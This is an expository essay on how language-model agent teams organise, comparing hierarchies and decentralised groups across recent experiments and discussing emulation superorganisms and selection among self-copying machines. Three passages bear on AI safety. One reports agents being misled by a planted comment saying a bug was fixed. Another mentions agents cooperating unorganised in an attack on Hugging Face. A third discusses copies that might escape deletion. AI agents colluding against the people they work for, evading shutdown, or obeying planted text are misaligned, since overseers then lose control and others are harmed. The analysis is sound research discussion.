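Malone assumed that workers and managers fail independently. If a shared flaw also stopped every agent on 1 per cent of days in the earlier example, it would add 1.5 to the expected loss of each structure. If coordinators failed as often as workers, the functional hierarchy would then lose 1.8 times as much as the decentralised market, instead of 2.8 times. The ranking would stay the same, but the relative differences in loss would be smaller.

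The experiment by Huang and colleagues likewise made only one agent faulty, which is the easier case for a team because the other agents may still notice the error. But they also found that the sound agents shared a weakness. All six systems could be misled into accepting faulty code by an added comment claiming that the bug had been fixed. Such a comment may fool both an agent that would otherwise catch the bug and the copy that checks its work.

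In MAD, debaters running on the same model also got stuck at times, repeating themselves without making progress. Adding obvious errors could break the loop, and in one setting it raised performance by as much as 12.1 per cent. A judge running on the same model may find the debaters' wrong answer convincing too.

Copies do not always fail at the same time, because they work in different contexts. A flaw that only a rare input triggers affects only the copies that receive that input. More copies can fail if agents pass the input on to one another. In a hierarchy, a supervisor could block the input before it reached other branches, but a supervisor that was itself affected could send it to all of them. A community with many channels has more agents that might warn the others, but also more routes by which the input can spread.

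Running different models in the same group makes shared flaws less likely, although models trained on similar data may still have some in common. It also means the operator can no longer replace any agent with any other, as they could with copies. The operator can also add checks that don't rely on a language model. Self-collaboration ran its code through an external compiler, and Huang and colleagues found that syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language, barely affected it. A compiler doesn't share the model's flaws, but it won't catch a loop that starts at 0 when it should start at 1.

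## Which structure performs better in experiments with language-model agents?

Neither hierarchies nor decentralised teams perform better in general. Both kinds of team can improve results on tasks that split into separate parts and worsen them on tasks where each step depends on the one before. The effect of using a team varies much more between tasks than between the two structures. The evidence comes from four groups of experiments, published in 2025 and 2026, in which agents worked together on a single shared task.

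### When a team beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison. The current version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five structures:

| Structure | How it works | Average turns per task |
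|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one context | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate in rounds and settle on an answer together | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns work, checks it and combines it | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also message each other | 44.3 |

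All the structures used the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also report giving each structure the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without equal budgets, a team might perform better only because it used more computing.

The paper's own figures suggest that the budgets were not equal. Single agents and centralised teams solved almost the same share of tasks, but single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The settings also allowed a single agent ten steps, while three workers under an orchestrator could take up to 45 in total. If the teams did have more computing, their losses to single agents are stronger evidence than their gains, which the extra computing could explain.

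The next table shows the share of tasks that single agents solved on five of the benchmarks, and how much higher or lower the teams scored relative to that share.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
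| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Hybrid teams did 39.1 per cent worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, where every other kind of team also did much worse. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, independent teams did 1.7 per cent better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19.2 per cent worse.

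Financial analysis suits a team because agents can work on its parts in parallel. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one at a time and covered less material.

Crafting an object in PlanCraft takes only a few steps, each dependent on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

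Kim and colleagues attribute the gain on web research to the size of the search. Agents can follow different leads at the same time and tell each other what they find, without waiting for an orchestrator to redirect them. But a gain of 9.2 per cent means about three more correct answers in every hundred questions. The gain also did not hold up when they tested three newer models on the same benchmark. Decentralised teams scored 48, 50 and 40 per cent, while centralised teams scored 48, 44 and 48 per cent.

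Across the five benchmarks in the table, decentralised teams averaged 48.9 per cent, single agents 47.7 and centralised teams 47.2. Whether a task could be split into parts therefore mattered far more than whether the team had an orchestrator.

### Checking work before combining it

An orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. In an independent team nobody compares the answers, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result.

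These numbers are easy to misread. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu's (2026) article about the paper's first version, described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. In the current version, it is an estimate of the extra computing caused by coordination failures, based on records of the agents' work. It is unclear why independent teams score highest on this measure, since they don't coordinate at all. Failure rates differed much less. Independent teams failed about 63 per cent of tasks and single agents about 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

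Counts of particular mistakes give clearer evidence that checking helps. Agents left out information established earlier at a rate of 24.1 per cent in independent teams, 11.2 in decentralised teams and 8.3 in centralised ones. The rates for contradictions were 16.8, 11.5 and 9.1 per cent. Most of the improvement thus came from agents of equal rank challenging each other, and an orchestrator added a little more. Hybrid teams used both methods, but misread messages and clashes over tasks were much more common in them (12.4 per cent) than in centralised teams (1.8 per cent).

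Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found a larger advantage for hierarchy. They gave seven agents roles such as chief executive, drafter and reviewer. In the flat version, all seven shared one discussion of up to three rounds. In the company-style version, three managers planned the work and decided whether the task needed only a drafter, a drafter and a reviewer, or a specialist as well. Another agent then wrote the final answer. In both versions, an eighth agent checked the answer's format. The table gives the flat team's score first and the company-style team's second.

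| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |

The company-style team did better than the flat team in seven of the nine cases and used 46 to 79 per cent fewer tokens in all nine. Part of the saving has little to do with authority, because seven agents in the flat team read and added to the same discussion, while the company's managers could leave a simple question to one drafter. A flat team might save many of the same tokens by letting unneeded agents stay silent. The company-style team still used about 4 to 22 times as many tokens as a single agent.

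Some SQuAD questions have no answer in the passage, and the correct response is to say so. With GPT-5 mini, the company-style team did this for 22.6 per cent of such questions and the flat team for 3.0 per cent. Even if every question had been unanswerable, this difference would explain only about 20 points of the almost 35-point gain. The company-style team's separate step for writing the final answer may also have helped, because the scoring rule counts how many words an answer shares with the correct one, which penalises long answers.

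The flat team did better in two cases, both on MuSR, where clues are scattered through a long story. Letting every agent see the whole discussion may help there, but the experiment did not test this.

### Seeing what others have finished

An orchestrator has to assign work before anyone has done it. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared this with three ways of letting agents choose their own roles, as part of a computational experiment with about 25,000 task runs:

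| Protocol | Who chooses the roles? | What an agent knows when it starts its work | Quality in a pilot with 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everybody | The role it has received | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | Everything that earlier agents have finished | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after all have announced their intentions | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
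| Shared | All agents at the same moment | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

A language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Quality is the sum of the four scores divided by 16, so its lowest possible value is 0.25.

In a larger test, 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning how to move a company to a new security system. The sequential protocol scored 14 out of 16 points (0.875), and the coordinator scored about 12.3 (0.767). The sequential protocol had a similar advantage with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

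Dochkina attributes the result to the information each agent receives. Suppose a task needs a legal review, a budget and a timetable. If three agents choose their parts at the same time, two may write the budget and none the timetable. If they work in turn, the third can see the finished legal review and budget, so it writes the timetable. A coordinator can also prevent duplication, but it has to guess in advance which parts the task will need.

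This comparison does not isolate the effect of having a coordinator, because the coordinated agents worked in parallel and could not build on each other's results, whereas the last of 16 agents in the sequence could read 15 finished contributions. A coordinator that handed out work one step at a time and passed on the results might do as well as the sequence. The sequence is slower, since its 16 agents act one after another, while the coordinator's team needs only two stages.

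The results also do not show that cooperative communities perform better in general. The designer fixed the order in which agents acted, so even the best protocol had some structure imposed from outside. The two protocols that left agents freest to organise themselves did clearly worse than the coordinator.

### Splitting the task or sharing control?

Most comparisons are between a fully centralised team and a fully decentralised one. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (October 2026), Peng, Lin and colleagues tested both extremes and 13 settings in between, using five agents that all ran on the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

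In the most centralised system, a planner chose workers, reviewed their results and revised the plan when necessary. In the most decentralised system, the agent holding the task decided whether to carry it out, split it or forward it to another agent. In the intermediate system, a coordinator divided the task into units, sent each at random to the centralised or the decentralised system, and combined the results.

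A number *d* between 0 and 1 set how much was left to the agents. For *d* above 0 and up to 0.5, the units were very small, and each went to the decentralised system with probability 2*d*. For *d* above 0.5, the units were larger, and the probability was 2*d* − 1. At *d* = 0.25, for example, the coordinator made very small units and sent about half of them to each system.

Both systems could use experience from earlier practice questions. For MMLU-Pro, Peng and colleagues tested experience from two sources, which makes six cases in all. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

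| Benchmark | Fully centralised | Split first, then almost all centralised (*d* = 0.0001) | Best setting in between | Fully decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7 | 75.0 | 88.7 | 95.3 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 48.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions), practice on BBH | 66.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 64.3 |
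| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 55.4 |
| SMFR (a further reasoning benchmark) | 24.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 4.2 |

A setting in between had the highest average in five of the six cases. Peng and colleagues warn that this does not show that mixing the two systems caused the gains. Judging by their figures, splitting the task often seems to have mattered more. At *d* = 0.0001, nearly every unit went to the centralised system, yet the score on SMFR rose from 24.3 to 41.1 per cent, the best result on that benchmark. The best MMLU-Pro result with practice on BBH came at *d* = 0.5, where the coordinator sent every unit to the decentralised system. In both cases, a central agent divided the work and combined the results, but one system handled all or nearly all of the units.

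The search also favoured intermediate settings, because it tested 13 of them and only two extremes. Most averages came from three runs, so the highest of the 13 will often be high partly by luck. On AIME, the intermediate settings ranged from 56.3 to 66.7 per cent, so the best one's lead of about five points over the centralised extreme may not hold up in more runs.

The centralised system's score on BBH is suspiciously low. The same model and planner scored more than three times as high when a coordinator split the questions first, which suggests that this planner handled whole questions badly. The low score is therefore weak evidence against central planning in general.

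Scores varied more from run to run when the units were larger, with variance 1.1 to 4.0 times as high as with smaller units. A larger unit leaves more decisions to the agents that receive it, so an early chance difference is more likely to change the outcome.

### Stronger and weaker models

Kim and colleagues report that teams bring little or no benefit once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still takes effort. They consider this their best-supported result. If it is right, teams should become less useful on any given benchmark as models improve.

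The support is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. Decentralised teams did better than single agents on Workbench, where single agents already solved 62.9 per cent of tasks, and centralised teams did worse on Terminal-Bench, where single agents solved only 34.4 per cent. The statistical test they cite (p = 0.004) shows that scores tend to be higher on tasks where single agents also do well. A separate term in their equation represents the shrinking benefit of adding agents, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.105) once they allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark.

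Dochkina found that weaker models may need more structure. Eight agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when they chose their own roles and 0.574 when their roles were fixed. GLM-5 agents scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. She argues that free choice requires agents that can judge their own competence. Claude agents chose to sit out 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with only 0.8 per cent for GLM-5 agents.

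This reversal has more to do with roles than with command. In the test with 16 agents, GLM-5 still did better under the sequential protocol (0.800) than under the coordinator (0.713). A model too weak to organise itself could apparently manage once it had a fixed order and could see finished work. Two models are too few to establish the level of ability at which the reversal occurs.

A centralised team can give its strongest model either to the orchestrator or to the workers. Kim and colleagues tried both on web research, using a strong and a weak model from each of three companies. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did slightly better than the reverse every time, scoring 21 against 19 per cent with OpenAI's models, 42 against 37 with Anthropic's and 23 against 18 with Google's. All six mixed teams scored below a team made up only of the stronger model. Huang and colleagues found that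 a faulty task-giver does more damage than a faulty worker, which is compatible with these results because a weaker orchestrator is not necessarily faulty.

### Larger groups and lost agents

From the small teams they studied, Kim and colleagues estimate that six agents would need about 69 turns for a task and ten agents about 157. So they expect that, if the total budget stays the same, each agent in a team of more than three or four will have too little left for its own reasoning. But when they tested teams of up to nine agents on two of Google's models, the weaker model did best with seven.

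Dochkina, by contrast, increased a group from 64 to 256 agents without any significant loss of quality (the scores were 0.964 and 0.967). These were her easiest tasks, which left almost no room for improvement, and about 45 per cent of the agents in the largest group did nothing. In an earlier series, going from 8 to 64 agents raised token use only from 3,164 to 3,537. If those figures cover the whole group, the average per agent fell from about 396 tokens to 55, so many of the added agents can hardly have contributed.

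The two results are therefore compatible. A group can grow without performing worse if the extra agents mostly avoid interfering with the others, but neither experiment shows that hundreds of agents can work closely together on one problem.

Dochkina also measured what she calls hierarchy depth, the length of the longest chain of agents that depended on one another. It averaged 1.22 on the easiest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest, in which several parties had conflicting interests. In another series it grew from 1.0 with 4 agents to 2.0 with 64. She interprets this as a shallow hierarchy that forms without a designer. But an editor depends on a writer's draft without taking orders from the writer, so the figures do not show that any agent commanded another. They also do not measure whether a few agents come to dominate a large group.

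In Dochkina's tests on groups of 32 agents, quality recovered within one round after she removed agents, removed a hub (an especially well-connected agent), or replaced the model behind a quarter of the agents. Every agent could reach every other, so losing the hub cut nobody off. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Malone's model, in which losing a coordinator is especially harmful. The tests used three ways of coordinating that were not among the four protocols in her main comparison, so they do not show how a sequential team would cope with these changes.

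### How well the results predict new cases

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their 260 configurations to predict how well a team would do. On configurations they had left out of the fitting, the equation had an R² of 0.373, meaning that it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. An equation that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so adding the measures of communication, overlap and error improved the prediction very little.

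Kim and Liu reported an R² of 0.513 for the equation in the first version of the paper, which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. The equation fits less well in the later version, which adds two benchmarks, and that is a reason to doubt that it would work well on a seventh.

Predicting which structure will do best is easier than predicting its score. Kim and colleagues report that the equation correctly predicted the best structure for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice among five structures. But for the three newer models, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid team would do best.

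Dochkina's results could be unreliable for other reasons. She is the paper's only author, she generated the tasks artificially, and language models did all the judging. She acknowledges that such judges may prefer long answers, and that she has not yet compared their scores with human ones. Some scores are hard to interpret. In one set of tests with fixed structures, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina sees this as a sign that strong models need freedom, but it could equally mean that the judge rewarded something other than good work.

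### Why the studies disagree

The word "centralised" covers very different teams in these experiments, and so does "decentralised".

| Study | Centralised team | Decentralised team | Which did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The orchestrator assigns, checks and combines work | Three agents debate | Depended on the task; close on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Managers choose a small group, which drafts and reviews | Seven agents share one discussion | Centralised in seven of nine cases |
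| Dochkina | A coordinator assigns roles, then agents work in parallel | Agents choose roles in turn or all at once | Choosing in turn; the coordinator beat choosing all at once |
| Peng and colleagues | A planner chooses workers and reviews their results | Agents carry out, split or forward tasks | Depended on the task |

Differences in what the agents could see and who checked their work explain much of the conflict between Wang and colleagues' results and Dochkina's. In both studies, the better team built on completed work in an orderly way, though only one of these teams had managers. In Wang and colleagues' study, the company-style team passed drafts to a reviewer, while the flat team put everything into one discussion. In Dochkina's, the sequential protocol gave each agent finished work and a clear turn, while the coordinator assigned roles and then left the agents to work separately.

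The studies also used different tasks. Wang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers that an agent could work out from the text it received. Kim and colleagues chose tasks in which agents had to act, see what happened and adjust, so a mistake could affect every later step. Dochkina's agents wrote plans and analyses with no single correct version. A reviewer can quite easily check an answer against a passage, but may not notice that a plan lacks a necessary part.

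None of these studies changed only who had the authority to decide. A cleaner test would give two teams the same agents, information and number of tokens, but have an orchestrator settle disagreements in one team and a vote settle them in the other. The difference in their scores would be a better estimate of the effect of putting one agent in charge.

### When agents have interests of their own

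Even a clean test of that kind would show only how well agents work together on a shared task. No agent in these experiments gained anything when its contribution was included in the final answer, or lost anything by staying silent.

The best protocol in Dochkina's experiment could work quite differently if the agents had separate interests. Suppose each of 16 agents earned money for its owner whenever the group used its work. Few would sit out voluntarily, and those early in the order could take the most profitable roles. An agent might also exaggerate how much it had finished so that later agents wouldn't take over its role. The agents would then have a reason to fight over the order, which was just a setting in the experiment.

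Checking would also change. A reviewer that competes with the drafter might reject good work, and one that hopes for favours later might approve bad work. An orchestrator could give the best assignments to agents with the same owner. In a debate, an agent might defend a wrong answer because its owner would profit from it, so agreement would no longer be a sign that the answer was right.

The results apply most directly to a single operator running many copies of a model on one job. They give that operator some reason to start with one agent, add others where the work can be divided, and have an agent check the parts before combining them.

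## Would artificial agents form hierarchies of their own accord?

Competition could favour large, unified groups of copies, but these groups would not necessarily have a chain of command. When designers leave agents free to build on one another's work, a minority does much more than the rest, but this does not give them authority. The evidence consists of essays about emulations (software copies of human brains), a mathematical model of a market, and one large experiment in which language-model agents shared a task.

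### Competition and the singleton

Competition can change a society of agents even if none of them plans the change, because the types that make more copies of themselves become more common. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2004 that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. Suppose one type of emulation spends some of its earnings on enjoyment, while another spends everything on making copies. If the two types start in equal numbers and the first makes nine copies for every ten that the second makes, the second outnumbers the first by about eight to one after 20 rounds.

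A singleton could stop this by limiting how many copies anyone makes. One competitor acting alone could not, because it would fall behind the others if it restrained itself. Competition would not necessarily produce a singleton just because one could remedy it, but Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that it might.

### How copies could become a superorganism

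Shulman started from the advantages of copying and deleting workers freely. People's output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An operator could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. But the copies would have to accept deletion, and an emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

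Training would benefit even more, because an operator could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, make the best performer the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The operator could also alter the emulations' software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery. Most such changes would do harm, but the few that helped would accumulate over generations.

The same method could select for loyalty. The operator could put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, observe their software directly, and keep a saved state whose motives it trusted. Every copy made from that state would start with those motives, but experience might later change them, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh one.

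Shulman gave several reasons why an emulation might agree. Some people believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and a copy can provide it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about each other. An emulation that makes two copies and cares equally about both is more likely to get what it wants if each copy also cares equally about both.

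Competition would then spread these groups. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, someone can profit by making another copy, so wages fall until they barely cover the rent. Suppose each emulation earns $1 an hour and pays $1 an hour for hardware. A superorganism whose members each earn $1.20 can offer $1.10 for the same hardware and still profit, but the other emulations cannot afford that rent. A small advantage in productivity could therefore be enough for superorganisms to displace emulations that refuse deletion.

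A country that banned such groups might have to drop the ban or lose power if another country allowed them and had much faster economic growth. Shulman expected superorganisms to predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition. He also thought they could create one by treaty. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides watching for violations. The teams would be allowed to send only short public messages, and their members would regularly be restored to saved states so that they couldn't use what they had learned for an attack. Extending such agreements to many superorganisms could produce a single world order.

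A group of agents counts as a superorganism if its members sacrifice themselves for shared aims, whether or not any of them gives orders. Copies of an agent that share one goal could divide their work by exchanging messages rather than following a leader. The strongest reason to expect authority is that something has to decide which saved state to copy and when to delete the copies. An agent that made both decisions alone would have more power than an ordinary manager, but the group could instead make them by a vote or a fixed rule.

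The argument applies only partly to other kinds of AI. Shulman's superorganisms win because their competitors are human minds that usually object to being deleted. But operators already start and end language-model agents without negotiating with them. If every competitor can do this, it gives nobody an advantage, and success has to depend on something else, such as better training or a more useful way of organising the copies.

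### Reasons to expect many competing groups

Replying to this argument in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson accepted that coordination can bring large gains, especially in war, but doubted that it requires shared values on a large scale. Parts of one brain share values more closely than members of a family or species do, and a team shares them more closely than a nation. Successful organisms and organisations enforce loyalty in small units and achieve much less of it in large ones. Hanson thought that even if emulations made shared values more useful, this would justify somewhat larger groups, not a worldwide one.

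His most specific objection is about innovation. A group that keeps making brief copies of one template loses what the copies learn on the job, because there may be no easy way to merge several minds that have adapted to different tasks. For example, if the template scores 8 at both tax law and shipping, while a specialist in either could score 10, using the template for both jobs gives a total of 16 instead of 20. A superorganism could keep a separate template for each job, but it would have to test each one's loyalty and prevent their values from drifting apart.

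Testing for loyalty could also have a drawback. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, so Hanson suspected that making them even more loyal would sacrifice something else, such as mental agility.

He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He noted that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough. The operator would need to find emulations that accepted such terms peacefully, but they would not have to be devoted to a larger group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop copies of other emulations from robbing or enslaving them. Extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same emulation would cost little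 more.

This reply is strong where courts work, but weaker in two cases that Shulman stressed: preventing piracy of valuable emulations, and competition between states that no higher authority can bind. A superorganism's members would not make unauthorised copies because they would want the group to profit, whereas an owner that relies on contracts has to catch the pirates.

The two positions overlap on groups of moderate size. Hanson expected all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained emulation, which would make coordination among them slightly easier. The positions differ mainly on how quickly it becomes harder to keep values aligned as the group grows. For current language-model agents, this may be fairly easy as long as their weights stay fixed and their instructions give them the same goal. Dai expected copies of one AGI to keep their values while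 specialising, but this is untested at that scale.

One reader of Hanson's reply argued that the members of a superorganism must put the group's needs, as expressed through a particular command hierarchy, above their own lives. Shared values in general would not be enough, the reader said, because a group could share the belief that the individual comes first. Members who did put the group first could differ about everything else. On this account, obedience could replace most of the shared values, so a superorganism of very diverse agents would depend on hierarchy more than one made of identical copies.

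### Machines that favour their own copies

Selection can also favour agents that no owner would choose. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a competitive economy in which machines produce both goods for people and more machines. People allocate a fixed supply of electricity among the machines, but each machine's software determines how its output is divided between goods and new machines. Each machine installs a copy of its own software on every machine it makes.

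Let *h* be the number of new machines that the software makes before it produces anything for people. An efficient machine has *h* = 1. If it produces 3 units of output, it uses one to replace itself and leaves two for people. If a copying error creates a machine with *h* = 1.01, that machine leaves 1.99 units for people, and machines like it slowly become more common because its copies inherit the error.

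If buyers can see exactly which software a machine runs, they can refuse to pay for copies of the faulty type. Its owner then gains less from running it and gives it less electricity, so it cannot outgrow the others. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, all receive the same electricity and the faulty type spreads. The only stable outcome has so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, leaving nothing for people.

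Ely and Szentes show that this outcome is also the only stable one when buyers can measure how many copies a machine makes with great but imperfect precision. Suppose measurement errors never exceed *a*, and let *G*(*x*) be the probability that an error is at most *x*. A faulty machine goes undetected if its measured number of copies is no higher than 1 + *a*, the highest reading an efficient machine can give. Even if buyers destroyed all its copies whenever they detected it, its numbers would grow each generation by a factor of at least

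*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

For example, if errors range up to 0.1 in either direction and become steadily rarer towards those limits, buyers detect a machine with *h* = 1.01 only 0.5 per cent of the time. Its growth factor is about 1.005, so the faulty type doubles in about 140 generations. With *h* = 1.05, buyers detect it 12.5 per cent of the time, which brings the factor down to 0.92, so a large fault is easier to contain than a tiny one.

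The proof depends on the largest errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect, 5 per cent of the time, the machine with *h* = 1.01, and destroying the copies they detected would reduce its growth factor to 0.96. The model also assumes that machines pass on their own software. An owner that installed a checked original on every new machine would remove a copying error after one generation, much as Shulman's operator prevents drift by returning to a saved state.

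The model therefore gives owners a reason to control copying centrally, even if they leave other decisions to the machines. It does not predict that one machine would command another, because it selects for making more copies, which a machine can do without directing others.

### Dependence, influence and authority

Easier communication could also produce larger units by letting agents specialise. When agents can easily find and use one another's skills, each can stop maintaining abilities that others provide. The group might then be able to maintain itself even though no member could do so alone, just as a body can survive although its muscle cells can't live long outside it. By Coase's reasoning, the result could be one large organisation or many closely connected ones. If the connected organisations adjusted to each other almost instantly, an observer might reasonably treat them as a single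 agent.

Specialists that depend on a group need not obey any one member. A chip maker and a power company can depend on each other without either being in charge. But one agent can gain authority over the rest if it controls something they cannot replace, such as the only supply of power. Agents with several suppliers could more easily refuse orders from any one of them.

People also use "hierarchy" to mean unequal influence, as when most agents build on the ideas of a few. An influential agent may have no right to assign tasks or overrule anyone. An agent has authority only if others follow its decisions even when they would have chosen differently. Dochkina's hierarchy depth does not directly measure influence or authority.

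Large-scale cooperation can start without an organiser. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of agents that were supposed to work in isolation had cooperated, without anyone organising them, in a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Unequal work among identical agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) measured how much inequality develops within groups of language-model agents. They did about 98,000 runs, with groups of 8 to 512 agents, on question-answering, reasoning, coding and planning tasks. All the agents in a group had the same model, tools and basic instructions. The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, which is long out of date.

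The researchers fixed who could communicate with whom, using seven arrangements: a chain, a star with one hub, a tree, a hierarchy, a sparse mesh, a fully connected group, and a network that directed agents to peers with good reputations. They did not tell the agents when to delegate or when to revise, contradict or merge claims. A claim is any intermediate result, such as a proposed solution or a criticism.

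Venkatesh and Cui measured concentration by counting the claims each agent produced. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 if all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 if one agent does everything. The last column gives the number of equally active agents that would produce the same concentration.

| Agents in the group | Share of work done by the most active tenth | Gini coefficient | Equivalent number of equal contributors |
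|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 | 7 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 | 26 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 | 93 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 | 328 |

Work became more concentrated in larger groups, but the word "elites" overstates the inequality. In the largest groups, agents in the most active tenth did on average about 3.7 times as much work as the others, but the others still did 71 per cent of the total. The number of claims is also an imperfect measure of influence, since an agent might write many that nobody uses.

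Better evidence of influence comes from which claims attracted further work. Venkatesh and Cui describe a process in which claims that have already attracted attention attract more. If claim *i* has led to *x*ᵢ later actions, the probability that an agent chooses it next is

*x*ᵢ^β / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ^β

where the sum covers all the available claims. If β is 0, past attention makes no difference. The estimate for GPT-4o-mini was 0.16, so a claim with 100 times as much past activity as another was only about twice as likely to attract the next action. Even a weak tendency like this can produce large differences when agents make many choices. Conditions with a higher β also had more concentrated work, with a correlation of 0.97.

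Some of this effect may come from the basic prompt, which told agents to build on useful earlier reasoning instead of repeating it and so would draw attention to existing claims. An agent may also return to a claim because it is good, and a good claim will already have attracted more work. The experiment therefore shows that inequality can arise among agents with identical models, but not that popularity alone causes it.

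The arrangement of communication made a considerable difference. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over different kinds of task:

| Arrangement | Share of work done by the most active tenth | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 17% | 43% |
| Hierarchy | 21% | 53% |
| Star | 32% | 47% |
| Fully connected | 32% | 48% |

Work was as concentrated in the fully connected group as in the star, even though only the star has a hub whose position can explain the concentration. Work was less concentrated in the hierarchy, so removing formal levels did not make contributions more equal. One possible reason is that agents in a fully connected group can all see and return to the same popular claim, whereas a hierarchy keeps some of the work in separate branches.

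The concentration of work also differed between models. The most active tenth of agents did 25 per cent of the work with GPT-4o-mini and 14 per cent with Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the four models tested. Four models from one period are too few to predict what much more capable agents would do.

### Too much branching and too little merging

Venkatesh and Cui also studied cascades, which consist of an initial claim and all the work that follows from it. Most cascades were small and a few were very large. The researchers fitted the number of actions in a cascade, *x*, with a truncated power law:

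*P*(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−α) *e*^(−*x*/*x*꜀)

Here α sets how quickly larger cascades become rarer, and the cutoff, *x*꜀, is the size at which they start to disappear almost entirely. With the estimated α of 2.22, a cascade twice as large is almost five times as rare, if both are well below the cutoff. But the fit is doubtful for the largest cascades. The cutoff for GPT-4o-mini was 57, which would make its largest observed cascade, of 1,320 actions, practically impossible.

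The mix of actions in the cascades suggests a more practical problem, which is that agents kept opening new lines of work without combining the results. Delegation rose from 30 per cent of actions in the median cascade to 45 per cent in the largest 1 per cent, while merging fell from 19 to 8 per cent. Among the runs with the most intense coordination, 68 per cent failed.

In response, the researchers added a rule that compared the estimated pressure to explore new possibilities in each cascade with the number of merges so far. When the gap grew unusually large, the rule postponed further branching, combined the agents' latest results into one claim, and sent that claim to the group. This raised the share of tasks solved by 2 to 12 per cent relative to the original rate, with the largest gains on planning tasks in densely connected groups. It also reduced the share of work done by the most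 active agents.

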